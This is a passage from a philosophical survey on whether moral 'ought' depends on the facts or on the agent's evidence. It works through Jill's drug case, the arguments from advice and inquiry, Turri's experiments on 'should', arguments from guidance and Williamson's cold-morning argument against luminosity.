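Fassio has proposed a way for objectivists to avoid this concession. He accepts that Jill ought to give A, in the same sense of "ought" that objectivists use elsewhere, and denies that objectivism implies otherwise. He argues that the facts that help determine what she ought to do include the fact that giving B or C would be reckless, even though this fact depends partly on what Jill does not know.

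According to Fassio, people have duties not to act recklessly or unsafely and to show proper respect for other duties. A modern version of the Hippocratic oath, for example, asks doctors to tread carefully in matters of life and death. In Jill's case, these duties outweigh her duty to cure John completely.

One might object that if C is the cure, giving it to John is safe, because he recovers in every similar situation in which he takes it. Fassio answers that we should assess the type of behaviour. A doctor who picks at random between drugs, one of which is deadly, will kill a patient in some very similar situation, even if she happens to cure John. This kind of danger does not depend on what anyone thinks about it.

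The proposal deals with both Zimmerman's and Kiesewetter's arguments. If Jill understands her duties, she believes that she ought to give A, so she does not knowingly do wrong by giving it. Enkrasia then requires her to intend to give A, which is what everyone thinks she should do.

It is less clear that the view is still objectivist. In a note to *What kind of perspectivism?*, Kiesewetter grants that objectivists can accept that some duties depend on what a person knows. A journalist may have a duty to double-check a story, but she would not have that duty if she already knew the story was true. For the objectivist, though, she has this duty whether or not she is aware of the considerations that create it. Fassio can likewise say that Jill would have a duty not to gamble with John's life even if it had never occurred to her that she was gambling.

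This duty is difficult to weigh against the others. If C is the cure, that fact is a reason to give C, but Jill's ignorance of it is part of what makes giving C reckless. In a footnote to the 2011 paper, Kiesewetter doubts that it makes sense to weigh a fact against a person's ignorance of it. Fassio agrees that Jill cannot do this herself, because if she knew that C was the cure, giving it would no longer be reckless. But he thinks that somebody else could, and that the reasons have their weights whether or not Jill can compare them.

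We can test this by changing the stakes. Suppose John's disease is so severe that a complete cure is worth 1,000 and relief only 100, while death is still −1,000. Guessing between B and C has an expected value of 0, so Jill should still give A. But the fact that C is the cure now counts for 900 against giving A. For Fassio to reach the right verdict, the duty not to be reckless must outweigh the 900 that John will actually lose, even though the reckless act, giving C, would have cured him.

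If recklessness counts for that much here, it should also count for a great deal in the case of the doctor with two pills. All her evidence indicates that pill B will kill her patient, so giving it to him would be about as reckless as an act can be. If the duty not to be reckless outweighs the fact that B would save his life, then she ought to give A, the pill that kills, and the objectivist now agrees with the perspectivist about the case that divided them. If it does not outweigh that fact, objectivists need to explain why the duty counts for less when the evidence indicates certain death than when it indicates an even chance of death. Fassio plausibly holds that our judgments tend to follow whichever duty has more at stake. But in the two-pill case each duty has a life at stake, one because B would in fact save the patient and the other because the evidence indicates that B would kill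 him.

### The same argument against other views

If a conscientious person never knowingly does wrong, objectivism is in trouble, but so is the view that our duties depend on our evidence. Littlejohn illustrates the problem for the second view with a case. Your patient will be very ill for a few days if you do nothing (−100), and a safe drug will make her feel much better (40). Your old statistics professor has two more drugs, one that cures quickly (80) and one that kills slowly (−200). He will tell you which is the cure if you answer a question correctly. Alphatown supplies 40 per cent of a firm's widgets and Betaville 60 per cent, and 3 per cent of Alphatown's are defective compared with 6 per cent of Betaville's. How likely is it that a defective widget came from Betaville? If you get this wrong, he will still name a drug, but there will be a 50 per cent chance that he is lying. You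 say 75 per cent, and he names one.

Littlejohn leaves the calculation to the reader. The answer is correct, since 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036, 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012, and 0.036 is three quarters of the total. Your evidence therefore guarantees that the drug he named is the cure, and on a view that counts everything your evidence implies, you ought to give it. But if you are bad at statistics, it would be mad to give it. Let *c* be your confidence in your answer. If the answer is wrong, the named drug has an even chance of killing your patient and is worth −60 on average. Giving it therefore beats the safe drug only if 80*c* − 60(1 − *c*) is greater than 40, which requires *c* to be above about 71 per cent.

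A doctor who distrusts her arithmetic will give the safe drug, though she may suspect that it is not what her evidence supports. Harry, the doctor Smith described in 2011, is closer to Jill's position because he knows that the cautious treatment a conscientious doctor would choose is not the best by Zimmerman's original standard. To accommodate Harry's case, Zimmerman changed the standard but kept his premise about conscientious people.

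An objectivist might say that Zimmerman should have given up the premise instead. Under any standard, someone may be unsure how it applies, know that the safe option falls short of it, and still choose that option for good reasons. Zimmerman's critic Littlejohn thinks such cases show that the moral "ought" is messier than the evidence-based view suggests, though he admits he cannot see what a principled and plausible objectivism would look like.

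Giving up the premise would protect objectivism about moral wrongness from Zimmerman's argument, but objectivism about the deliberative "ought" would still face the simplest argument from Jill's case, which does not use the premise. That argument requires only that Jill ought to give A, in the sense of "ought" that settles what to do. The objectivist cannot use Harry's case to deny this, because that case counts against Zimmerman only if Harry ought, in the same sense, to choose the cautious treatment.

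## Advice, inquiry and ordinary judgments

Suppose Jill has a colleague who knows that drug C is the cure. She asks him what she ought to do, and he says, "You ought to give C." This is plainly good advice, and it also seems to be true and to answer her question. But relative to the evidence she has when he speaks, she ought to give A, the safe drug. If that evidence settles what she ought to do, her colleague has told her something false.

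This is the argument from advice, one of two related problems that Kiesewetter considers the most serious challenge to perspectivism. The way such conversations continue strengthens it. If Jill has concluded that she ought to give A, her colleague can say, "No, you ought to give C," and she can answer that he is right and she was mistaken. They could hardly disagree in this way if they meant different things by "ought". Thomson pressed the argument against perspectivists, and Zimmerman notes that she holds there is only one "advice" sense of the word.

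The other problem is the argument from inquiry. Suppose Jill must treat John tomorrow and stays up tonight reading medical journals. She would say she is trying to find out which drug she ought to give him. Perspectivists can easily explain why she ought to read the journals, since her evidence suggests that doing so may help John. They have more trouble explaining how she could be *finding out* what she ought to do. If that depends on the evidence she has tomorrow, her reading changes the answer instead of uncovering it. If she only wanted to reach a true answer, she could skip the reading or even destroy the journals, because the answer would depend on whatever evidence she had left.

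Objectivists hold that there is a fact about which drug Jill ought to give, and that the journals and her colleague can help her discover it. But objectivists should not equate what you objectively ought to do with what you ought to do if you have full information. As the blog post *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020) warns, that would bring back the objection that, on their view, nobody ever ought to learn anything.

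### Advisers who know only a little more

Graham uses advice to argue against subjectivism. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* replies that advisers who know only a little more than the agent also use "ought", just as advisers who know everything do. They recommend whatever has the highest expected value on their better but still incomplete evidence.

The hydrologist at the mine was an adviser of this kind. The advice to block shaft A was excellent, since it was certain to save nine of the ten miners. But following it gave the rescuers no chance of doing what they objectively ought to do, while leaving both shafts open would have given them a one-half chance. Objectivists therefore cannot say that good advisers always help people to do what is objectively right. If "You ought to block A" is true when the hydrologist says it, as it seems to be, the argument from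 advice counts against objectivism too.

### Saying something false for a good reason

Zimmerman at first accepted that the colleague's advice to Jill is false. According to Kiesewetter, Zimmerman originally replied that the colleague may still be permitted, or even obliged, to give it because doing so has the best prospects. A doctor might tell a white lie for the same reason. But Jill would think her colleague was right, not that he had told her a useful lie, and Zimmerman later agreed that his reply was inadequate.

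Others have said that the adviser states something that will become true once the advice is given. Kiesewetter traces this idea to Prichard and Ross, and borrows a comparison from John Gibbons. If you ask a stranger for directions and he says, "You want to go left at the light," you don't want to go left yet, but you will once he has told you. Similarly, Jill's colleague makes it true that she ought to give C by telling her so. The comparison is not very close, because Jill asked what she ought to do, whereas you didn't ask the stranger what you wanted. On this account, the answer to Jill's question is still false when she hears it.

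### Different information, the same values

Björnsson and Finlay hold that the adviser can speak truly because his "ought" is relative to better information than Jill's. Kiesewetter objects that Jill and the adviser then talk past each other, since her question and his answer are relative to different information. Björnsson and Finlay's compromise is that Jill is asking what she ought to do given the best information she will have by the time she acts. This avoids the problem in most cases, but they must still explain how an adviser helps someone who would have reached a true answer without him.

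They answer, as they did about the physicist at the mine, that people deliberate to protect things they value, not to reach true conclusions about what they ought to do. To sharpen the point, they suppose that the physicist's data are hard to interpret. If she shares them, there is a 99 per cent chance that the man in charge will correctly conclude that he ought to block A, which will save all ten miners, and a 1 per cent chance that he will misread the data and leave both shafts open, which will save nine. If she keeps quiet, he is certain to leave both shafts open and to be correct, given what he knows, that he ought to. Sharing the data makes him slightly less likely to answer his question correctly, but she obviously should share them, because doing so raises the expected number of survivors from 9 to 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 9 = 9.99.

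An objectivist can reply that if the man is asking what he objectively ought to do, he is certain to get the answer wrong without the data and very likely to get it right with them. So the physicist's case alone does not show that advice is more about values than about true answers. But the objectivist cannot say the same about the hydrologist, whereas Björnsson and Finlay can say that both advisers help the rescuers to save lives.

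They add that the values must remain separate. If the man's only aim were to save *all* the miners, he ought to gamble on one of the shafts. He leaves both open because he cares about each miner's life.

### Kiesewetter's account of time

Kiesewetter thinks that perspectivists have been looking at the wrong evidence. When Jill asks her colleague what she ought to do, she has not yet acted, and her evidence may change before she does. So we have to decide whether her duty depends on her evidence when somebody makes the judgment or on her evidence when she acts. Kiesewetter chooses the second, in a view he calls static perspectivism:

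A person ought to do something at time *t* if and only if she ought to do it relative to the evidence available to her at *t*.

The colleague's advice is now literally true, because by the time Jill acts, what he told her will have given her evidence that C is the cure. She was also mistaken to think that she ought to give A, so she can sensibly retract that judgment.

There are also reasons to accept this view that don't involve advice. When we look back on a decision, we judge it by the evidence the person had when she made it, so it would be surprising if we had to judge a future decision differently. And if Jill knows that somebody in the room can identify the cure, it would be odd for her to say that she ought to give A. She should say that she doesn't yet know what she ought to do.

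Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this makes advice strangely indirect. The colleague seems able to infer that Jill ought to give C just from the fact that C is the cure, without wondering whether she will believe him. Kiesewetter replies that the truth of a claim can depend on conditions nobody thinks about. For example, Jill can have duties only if she is alive, but her colleague does not consider whether she is alive before advising her.

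Cases are harder when the information may never reach her. Kiesewetter's verdicts depend on what evidence she will have when she acts.

| The colleague knows that C is the cure, and | Jill ought to give |
|---|---|
| he tells her and she believes him | C |
| he tells her, but she distrusts him for no good reason | C |
| he tells her, but she has good reason to distrust him | A |
| he cannot reach her before she must act | A |
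| he could tell her but refuses | A |

The second verdict follows because Jill would believe her colleague if she used her rational capacities properly. In the third case, she has reason to distrust him, and acting on his word would mean taking a drug from him that may well be lethal.

In the fourth and most important case, the colleague is watching through soundproof glass and may well think, "She ought to give C." Kiesewetter answers that on reflection he should agree that Jill ought to give A, however much he regrets that he can't reach her, because anything else would be an unacceptable risk for her to take. He can still think that she ought to give C *relative to all the facts*. This seems right about the decision Jill faces. The colleague will hope that she gives C even though she ought to give A, but if she picks C on a whim, he will also think that she has gambled with John's life.

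The verdict about the silent colleague is harder to accept. On this account, he could truly say "You ought to give A" while knowing that A is not the cure. Kiesewetter says the remark is true but misleading, because someone who tells you what you ought to do normally implies that he is drawing on the best information he could give you, and the colleague is not. The same explanation must also cover a worse colleague, who intends to stop Jill from giving the cure and recommends A. Kiesewetter considers this advice correct but deficient, because the colleague could help Jill much more by giving up his plan.

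One might prefer to say that such advice is false, as Zimmerman's later reply implies. He interprets Jill's question as "What would I be obliged to do later if, from now until then, you and I both did what we ought to?" A colleague who did what he ought to would not obstruct her, so the truthful answer is to give C. But in a case Kiesewetter calls Jackass, Jill asks a colleague who knows which drug is the cure, and he just shrugs. Jill can work out that if they both did what they ought to, he would tell her, and she would then be obliged to give B or C. So on Zimmerman's interpretation, she knows that giving A is the wrong answer to her question. A conscientious doctor would still give A, which is the same objection Zimmerman had raised against objectivism. Kiesewetter suggests changing "you and I" to "I", but then the obstructive colleague's advice is true again.

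### Finding out and being helped

Static perspectivism does not solve the problem of inquiry, because it still makes Jill's duty tomorrow depend on whatever evidence she has then. Her duty also cannot depend on the best evidence she could get. She might search the library all night without success, when a phone call to a former colleague would have given her the answer. If she had no reason to call him, his knowledge was not really within her reach.

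Kiesewetter's solution is the second stage of his account, dynamic perspectivism. It treats the journals like the laboratory's unopened letter, so what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she would have by tomorrow if she looked for it as she ought to. If the journals she ought to read tonight would reveal that C is the cure, it is already true tonight that she ought to give C, and she finds this out by reading them. If she goes to bed instead, it will no longer be true in the morning. Kiesewetter compares this to "She has a new haircut", which can be true today and false in two months, regardless of who says it.

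Whether she ought to open a journal now depends only on her present evidence, because opening it is an immediate act. This stops an apparent regress, in which whether she ought to look for evidence might depend on what she would learn if she looked for evidence about whether to look.

The colleague still presents a problem. Jill may have had no reason to seek him out, and without him she would have correctly concluded that she ought to give A. By telling her about C, he replaces one true answer with another. Kiesewetter concedes that the colleague does not, strictly speaking, help her find a true answer, and borrows Björnsson and Finlay's idea that deliberation also aims at what is good. On this view, the colleague helps Jill by helping her cure John.

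Kiesewetter supports this with a comparison to belief. If a coin has landed where you can't see it, you ought not to believe that it landed heads, even if it did. You wait for evidence because you still care about the truth. MacFarlane and Kolodny use a similar example to support the other side. In *What You Ought to Believe*, they add a second person who peeks at the coin and sees heads. They argue that if what you ought to believe depends only on what you have justification for, we cannot explain how this person uses "ought" in advising you. The coin example therefore doesn't settle the matter on its own, but it does show that a person can aim at one thing and have a duty defined by another.

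The concession about the colleague is a real drawback, since it was natural to think he was helping Jill answer her question. But it helps objectivists less than one might expect, because they have the same trouble with the hydrologist. Kiesewetter's account also keeps a single "ought" for Jill and her adviser, and it gives the sensible verdict when the adviser cannot reach her.

### Experiments on "should"

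Philosophers have mostly relied on their own sense of what it is natural to say in these cases. In *Evidence of Factive Norms of Belief and Decision* (2015), Turri instead asked other people, to test the idea that we should believe a claim, or act on it, only if it is true. Critics had called this idea obviously contrary to ordinary practice, because someone who believes or acts on a falsehood with excellent evidence for it seems to do nothing she shouldn't.

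In the experiment on decisions, 200 people living in the United States each read a short story online. In one story, Maria owns more than ten thousand watches and keeps an inventory, which she knows to be extremely accurate but not perfect. Her partner tells her that if she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, she needs to make an appointment to revise their insurance policy, which will take several hours, and that otherwise she doesn't. The inventory lists the watch. Half the readers then learned that the inventory was right, and half that this was one of the rare cases where it was wrong. Other participants read a matching story about a manager and a list of employees. Everyone completed a sentence about whether the character in their story should make the appointment, choosing one of six answers ranging from "definitely should" to "definitely should not".

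In a separate experiment, 201 people judged what the character should *believe*. In a later one, 300 people answered both questions about the watch story. The table gives the percentage who chose either of the two most definite positive answers.

| Question | People asked | Inventory right | Inventory wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to believe | 201 | 82% | 18% |
| Whether to make the appointment | 200 | 88% | 22% |
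| What to believe, repeated | 149 | 83% | 17% |
| Whether to make the appointment, repeated | 151 | 88% | 24% |

These differences are very large, given that Maria has the same inventory and reads the same entry in both versions. In the first experiment on decisions, when the inventory was wrong, the most common answer was that she "definitely should not" make the appointment.

Turri also asked 153 people to rate Maria's evidence. When the inventory was right, 94 per cent rated her evidence as at least somewhat good, but when it was wrong, only 57 per cent did. The final experiment counts against the idea that people judged what Maria should do by her evidence and merely thought less of that evidence when it misled her. Both the truth and people's ratings of whether Maria *knew* that she had the watch helped to predict what they thought she should do, but their ratings of her evidence made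 no significant further difference.

Turri concludes that people should act on a claim only if they know it. This view overlaps with objectivism but differs from it. It implies that the doctor with two pills should not act on her false belief that A will cure her patient, but it does not tell her to give B, because she doesn't know that B will cure him either. Jill can act on her knowledge that A is safe and that either B or C is lethal.

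### Later studies

Later work has tested related claims about what people should say or believe. Critics reported that when a story about an assertion did not mention that the source was fallible, most participants judged that a false assertion should be made. In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, Turri describes a preregistered attempt to replicate this finding, which produced the opposite result. In *Evaluating objections to a factive norm of belief*, Turri answers three objections that Weissglass raised to the studies of belief.

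A large replication project went against another of Turri's findings. The *Registered Replication Report* tested 4,724 people in 19 regions and found some reluctance to say that a person knows something when her justified belief is true only by luck. The original study by Turri and his colleagues had found no evidence of such reluctance. The project concerned "knows", not "should", so it is not a failed replication of the results about Maria.

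We should also be careful when applying findings about assertion to action. In the two experiments in *The distinctive "should" of assertability* (2017), people judged whether an assertion should be made and rated its truth, morality, rationality, etiquette, legality and folly. Truth ratings best predicted those judgments. The paper presents this as support for the idea that assertion has its own "should". If so, that "should" may not be the one Jill uses when choosing a drug.

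### From ordinary speech to the deliberative ought

The experiments on decisions do show that objectivists use "should" in a way that ordinary speakers also use it. Most participants said that Maria should not make the appointment, despite her excellent evidence, so philosophers did not invent the sense in which Chen should not have flipped the switch. The results also count somewhat against Kiesewetter's account. Because nobody can warn Maria, his account implies that she ought to make the appointment, as most participants denied, just as it implies that Jill ought to give A when her colleague is behind the glass.

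But they may not have been answering Maria's question. Her partner's instructions already make the need for an appointment depend on whether she has the watch. Once readers learn that she does not have it, they can infer that she doesn't need an appointment. "Doesn't need to" was not among the six answers, so some people who chose "should not" may have meant only that she didn't need to make one.

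Like the colleague behind the glass, participants also knew something that Maria did not. Several theories predict that the colleague will say "should" in accordance with what he knows. Objectivists expect this because he knows the relevant facts. Contextualists and relativists expect it because they relate "ought" to the information of a speaker or an assessor, and here the information is his. A Divider would add that he is using the objective sense, and nobody denies that this sense exists.

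*A brief note on the ambiguity of 'ought'* makes a similar criticism of a survey on a different principle, that people ought to do only what they can. Because "ought" has several senses, the researchers needed to make sure participants were using the relevant one. Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi, in *"Ought Implies Can," Framing Effects, and "Empirical Refutations"*, also found some evidence that people's "ought" judgments vary with whether they are considering their own acts or somebody else's (an actor-observer effect). This may matter for Turri's study, because the deliberative "ought" is the one people use in deciding how to act themselves, and Turri's readers were observing Maria.

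A three-option case would be a better test. Researchers could tell one group that C is the cure, tell a second group only what Jill knows, and give a third group information like the hydrologist's, which is better than Jill's but does not identify the best drug. If people use "should" as objectivists do, the second group will say Jill should not give A. If they use it as contextualists suggest, each group will recommend the drug that is best given its own information. If they judge by Jill's evidence, all three groups will say she should give A.

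Even a clear result would not help Jill decide which drug to give. Suppose everyone in the first group said she should give C. She would still have to choose without knowing what they knew, and if she believed she ought to give A, enkrasia would require her to intend to give A. An objectivist could cite the survey as evidence about what "ought" means. A perspectivist could answer that if ordinary speakers use the word that way, Jill needs a different word for her question.

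## Must an ought be usable by the person it binds?

Jill asks what she ought to do because she has to decide, and many perspectivists think that an answer she couldn't use wouldn't answer her question. The idea goes back at least to Prichard, who complained that on the objective view nobody ever knows that she has a particular duty. He also complained, in a passage quoted in Way and Whiting's *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* (2016), that if our duties depend on the facts of the situation, then even when we have them, "we can never, strictly-speaking, do a duty" for the reason that it is a duty. Suppose Prichard's driver slows down as she comes out of the side road, and there is traffic that makes it her duty to slow down. She doesn't know about the traffic, so she can't be slowing down because of it.

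Prichard wanted us to be able to know our duties and to act for the reasons behind them. These are different demands, and recent perspectivists have relied mostly on the second.

### Acting for the right reasons

Errol Lord has defended a version of this argument, which Way and Whiting set out roughly as follows:

1. If you ought to do something, you are able to do it for the right reasons, meaning the reasons that make it true that you ought to do it.
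2. If you are able to do it for those reasons, they fall within your perspective.
3. Therefore, if you ought to do something, the reasons that make this true fall within your perspective.

If the doctor with two pills ought to give B, that is because B will cure her patient. But she thinks B is lethal, so she cannot give it for that reason. It follows that she has no duty to give it.

Way and Whiting reply that "able" has two meanings. Serena, a tennis player, is on a plane with her racket in the hold. She has the general ability to serve, since she knows how, but not the specific ability to serve now. If the argument concerns general ability, objectivists can accept premise 1. The doctor is able to give patients pills because the pills will cure them, and probably does so regularly. But then premise 2 is false, because she keeps this general ability even when she is wrong about a particular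 pill. If the argument concerns specific ability, premise 2 is plausible, but premise 1 becomes a much stronger claim that needs support.

Philosophers often say that reasons must be able to move us, but their arguments usually need only the weaker claim about general ability. For example, some argue that the benefits of holding a belief are never reasons to hold it, because nobody can come to believe something just by learning that the belief would be useful. This argument concerns a whole kind of consideration, so it need not trouble an objectivist.

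Lord supports the stronger claim by appealing to credit. Kant's shopkeeper charges an inexperienced customer a fair price, but only because honesty is good for business. He does what he ought to do but deserves no credit, because he does not do it for the right reasons. Lord thinks it implausible that a person could have a duty she cannot fulfil in a way that deserves credit.

Way and Whiting offer a counterexample. A patient has a painful and fatal disease. Drug A would save her life, and drug B would only relieve her pain. The doctor knows this and knows that she can try only one of them. She does not know, and has no reason to suspect, that she is unable to give A. She gives B. Since she cannot give A, she has no duty to give it, and since doing nothing would be worse, she ought to give B. But she deserves no credit for doing so, because as far as she can tell she is letting her patient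 die. Lord cannot reply that she ought to give A anyway, because his own first premise implies that people ought to do only what they can.

A perspectivist might say that the doctor ought to *try* to give A, which she could do with credit. Way and Whiting answer that she may be unable even to try, as a loving parent may be unable to try to kill her children. They also describe a version in which trying to give A has a lower expected value than trying to give B. Saving the patient with A is worth 1 and relieving her pain with B is worth 0.8. Relative to what the doctor knows, she has a 70 per cent chance of being able to give A and is certain to be able to give B. The expected value of trying is therefore 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B, so she ought to try to give B. They think it would still be callous of her to try to give B if she reasonably believed that she could give A. This is hard to judge,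 partly because few people think relieving a patient's pain is worth 80 per cent as much as saving her life.

Even without these additions, the original example undermines Lord's argument for premise 1. The doctor gives B because it will relieve her patient's pain, and that also seems to be why she ought to give it. But the example doesn't refute the premise itself. Perspectivists can still believe it, though they have not yet given objectivists a reason to accept it.

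### A theory that can sometimes guide

Fox tries to refute objectivism with a much weaker assumption:

1. A normative theory can sometimes correctly guide what a person does.
2. If objectivism is true, no theory can ever do this.
3. Therefore, objectivism is false.

A normative theory here is something like utilitarianism or Kantianism. Somebody must be able to apply it properly and act on the result, but it need not be true, help everyone, or cover every case of ignorance. Objectivists can hardly deny this weak requirement, so the argument depends on premise 2. That premise looks false, because an objectivist who believes in utilitarianism and knows which charity does the most good can surely give to it for that reason.

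Fox defends the premise with an account of what correct guidance involves. Suppose Jim believes in utilitarianism and thinks he ought to give much of his money to charity, but is too weak-willed to do it. A demon enjoys making such people behave, so it tampers with Jim's brain, and he gives the money. Jim did what utilitarianism requires, but the theory did not guide him, because he did not reason from it to the act.

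According to Fox, to reason correctly from a theory, a person must believe that some fact is a decisive reason for the act, and the theory must count that fact as decisive. She must also believe this for the reason the theory gives. Suppose you repay a loan because you promised to, and you think promises matter because God commands us to keep them. Kantianism has not guided you, even if it also requires you to repay the loan.

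Objectivists about belief hold that you may believe something if and only if it is true, whatever your evidence. Fox thinks that objectivists about action should accept this view too. "Ought" seems to express the same notion whether we apply it to acts or to beliefs. The argument from advice also applies to both, since a friend who has seen how a coin landed can tell you what you ought to believe about it. A mixed view, on which what you ought to believe depends on your evidence but what you ought to do depends on all the facts, strangely implies that the doctor with two pills ought to believe that she ought to give A, but ought not to intend to give it. She would violate enkrasia by meeting both requirements.

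Fox argues that if objectivism about belief is true, the only reason to believe a claim is that it is true. A reason must be able to make a difference to what a person may do or believe, and under objectivism evidence could not. For example, whether you may believe that a candidate won an election would depend only on whether she won, even if all your evidence suggested otherwise.

But Fox argues that nobody can believe a moral claim for the reason that it is true. In one example, a woman finds it self-evident that killing for fun is wrong, while a badly misguided man finds it equally self-evident that it is permissible. They seem to have formed their beliefs in the same way. His belief is false, so he cannot hold it because it is true, and presumably she does not hold hers for that reason either. So if objectivism is right, nobody ever has the right reason for thinking that a fact is a decisive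 reason to act, and no theory ever correctly guides anyone.

The argument therefore depends on several much bolder claims as well as its modest first premise. The claim about the man and the woman resembles a familiar argument that someone who sees a dagger can have no better reason to believe in it than someone who hallucinates one. Some philosophers reject that argument because they think people can have different reasons even when they can't tell their situations apart. An objectivist could say the same about moral insight, though Fox is right that this would commit the objectivist to a controversial view of how we know moral truths.

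### Objectivism about belief

McHugh and Way (2017), in *Objectivism and Perspectivism about the Epistemic Ought*, attack objectivism about belief more directly. One of their arguments resembles the one from Jill's case. A doctor who has irrefutable evidence that a certain drug is the cure, and who needs to make up her mind, ought to believe that it is the cure. Objectivists think she still ought to believe this if some of the evidence is out of her reach. If she knows that objectivism is true, she can then work out that she ought not to suspend judgment. But without the missing evidence, suspending judgment is the only sensible thing for her to do, just as giving the safe drug is for Jill.

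Objectivists can reply that we are permitted to believe truths but never required to, though they have no such reply in Jill's case. McHugh and Way call this reply surprising but perhaps defensible. Objectivists could also use Graham's answer about Jill, that the doctor accepts a small wrong to avoid the risk of a greater one. It is less clear that this works for beliefs, because a false belief is not always much worse than failing to form a true one.

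Their other argument is about guidance. We believe that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has always risen before. If we reason well from good evidence that nothing outweighs, our belief is permissible, and we hold it *because* it is permissible. But according to objectivism about belief, this belief is permissible because the sun will in fact rise tomorrow. Tomorrow's sunrise explains neither the earlier sunrises nor our belief. So on this view, the belief's permissibility is not why people who reason impeccably from past sunrises hold it.

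An objectivist might answer that the past sunrises and tomorrow's sunrise each make the belief permissible. McHugh and Way reply that the evidence would then make no difference, because the belief would be permissible if true and impermissible if false, whatever the evidence. They also doubt that a permission can guide someone who ignores a much stronger reason. A man who has promised to meet a friend for lunch, but goes only because he will enjoy it, can be criticized even though he turns up.

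In *Guided by the Truth*, Whiting answers both this argument and Fox's without endorsing objectivism. He grants that objectivism about action and objectivism about belief are either both true or both false, but denies that truth is the only reason to believe something. Wet streets, for example, count in favour of believing that it is raining, and we reason well when we infer rain from them. For Whiting, that is enough to make them a reason, even if they never change what we are permitted to believe.

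Fox also argues that two facts can both be reasons only if it sometimes makes sense to weigh them together. According to Fox, it never makes sense to weigh the fact that it is raining against the state of the streets when deciding whether to believe that it is raining. Whiting replies that this rule would exclude too much. The fact that some pills will save Sherman's life is a reason to give them to him, and so is the fact that they will save somebody's life, but nobody should weigh both, because that would count the same thing twice.

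As for guidance, Whiting imagines that Marcie gives Sherman the pills because of his symptoms. Her act is right because he needs the pills, not because he has the symptoms, but the symptoms are conclusive evidence of his need. It would be perverse to deny that she is responding to what makes her act right. If evidence can connect us to our reasons in this way, objectivists can say the same about the sunrise. They can also accept Fox's first premise, because people sometimes have good evidence about what will happen. The doctor with two pills has no such evidence, but Fox's premise does not require theories to guide everyone.

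A simpler argument from McHugh and Way is harder to answer. Suppose the doctor with two pills is permitted, on her evidence, to believe that A is the cure. She thinks, "A is the cure, so I ought to give A, so I shall give A." This looks like good reasoning, and good reasoning from a permitted belief seems to lead to a permitted intention. If she may intend to give A, surely she may give it. An objectivist about action can block the argument by also being an objectivist about belief and denying that the doctor is permitted to believe that A is the cure. That sounds harsh, since she has reviewed the evidence carefully, but objectivists already say that she acts wrongly without deserving blame, and they can say the same about her belief.

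McHugh and Way suggest a gentler way to describe the doctor. A belief is *correct* if and only if it is true, and when we think about a question we are trying to reach a correct belief. What we ought to believe depends instead on our reasons. So the doctor's belief is incorrect, but she is permitted to hold it. This resembles Spelman's proposal to separate the act that is in fact best from the act that is obligatory.

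### Usable by whom, and how?

Graham discusses a stronger demand than Fox's, namely that morality must guide people in every situation they might face, and asks whom a moral theory has to guide. No theory is usable by a small child who lacks the concepts of right and wrong, but perhaps morality does not apply to small children. It does apply to an adult who has these concepts but makes a logical mistake whenever she applies a general principle to a particular case, and no theory is usable by her either. We could require a theory to be usable only by people who are minimally rational, but then we would need to know how rational they must be, and why a theory may be unusable by someone who reasons badly but not by someone who is ignorant of the facts.

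It is also unclear what using a theory involves. A theory that permits you to drink either orange juice or apple juice is not defective for failing to help you choose between them. Graham argues that even an objective theory can help someone who is uncertain. In one example, Lopez can press a button or do nothing. Pressing it has a 50 per cent chance of producing more happiness than doing nothing, and otherwise makes no difference. If she comes to believe that she ought to produce as much happiness as possible, and presses the button for that reason, she has used the theory.

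This case is too easy, because Lopez knows that pressing the button cannot be wrong: at worst, it is exactly as good as doing nothing. Jill's position is more difficult, and Graham offers an analogy for cases like hers. A purely selfish man comes to accept hedonism, the theory that how well off he is depends only on his pleasures and pains. He applies a reasonable decision theory to its verdicts about possible outcomes and acts on the result. He has used hedonism, although it is not about his beliefs or evidence. A conscientious person could use an objective moral theory in the same way. One might object that the man needs decision theory as well as hedonism. Graham replies that people who follow a subjective theory also need something extra, since they have to deduce what it implies for their own case, and he sees no reason to allow deduction but not decision theory.

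The two kinds of help differ slightly. Jill can deduce from a subjective theory the act that she ought to do according to that theory. If she applies decision theory to an objective theory, she arrives at drug A, which she ought *not* to give according to the objective theory. Hedonism does not have this problem, because it ranks lives and makes no claim about what anyone ought to do. A perspectivist can accept an objective ranking of outcomes and add that Jill ought to choose the best bet. So Graham has shown that Jill can use an objective theory to decide, but not that she can do what she ought to do according to it, and his opponents might reasonably have wanted both.

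### The cold morning

Perspectivists may not be able to meet Prichard's demand that we be able to know our duties. They hold that an agent's duties depend on her evidence or beliefs, so she can know her duties only if she can tell what her evidence or beliefs are. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that she sometimes can't.

Call a condition luminous if, whenever a person is in it, she is in a position to know that she is. Feeling cold seems a good candidate. Imagine a woman who feels freezing cold at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. She thinks all morning about how she feels, so if she is in a position to know that she feels cold, she does know it. Divide the morning into milliseconds. The following claims cannot all be true:

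1. At dawn she feels cold.
2. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she feels cold.
3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
4. At noon she does not feel cold.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that she knows at dawn that she feels cold. By claim 3, she still feels cold a millisecond later, so by claim 2 she knows it then too. We can repeat these two steps until we conclude that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts claim 4. Claims 1 and 4 are part of the story, so we have to give up 2 or 3.

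Williamson gives up claim 2. The woman cannot detect what changes in a millisecond, so she is almost equally confident at neighbouring moments. If she had stopped feeling cold at the later moment, her confidence then would be misplaced, and her confidence just before would have been right only by luck. Knowledge must be more reliable than that. Bradley states the principle in terms of safety, meaning that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. So at some point near the end of her cold spell, the woman feels cold but is not in a position to know it.

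Claim 3 does not depend on the vagueness of the word "cold", although the argument looks like the old puzzle in which we remove grains from a heap one by one and never reach a point where it stops being a heap. If we gave "cold" an exact boundary, the woman still couldn't tell exactly when she crossed it.

A more serious reply is that feeling cold and judging that one feels cold are too closely connected for the judgment to be mistaken. Fox suggests something similar about pleasure, though not in reply to Williamson: if it seems to me that I am having a pleasant experience, perhaps I am having one. This reply might work for a few sensations, but it does not help much with duties, because evidence can seem to support a conclusion that it does not support.

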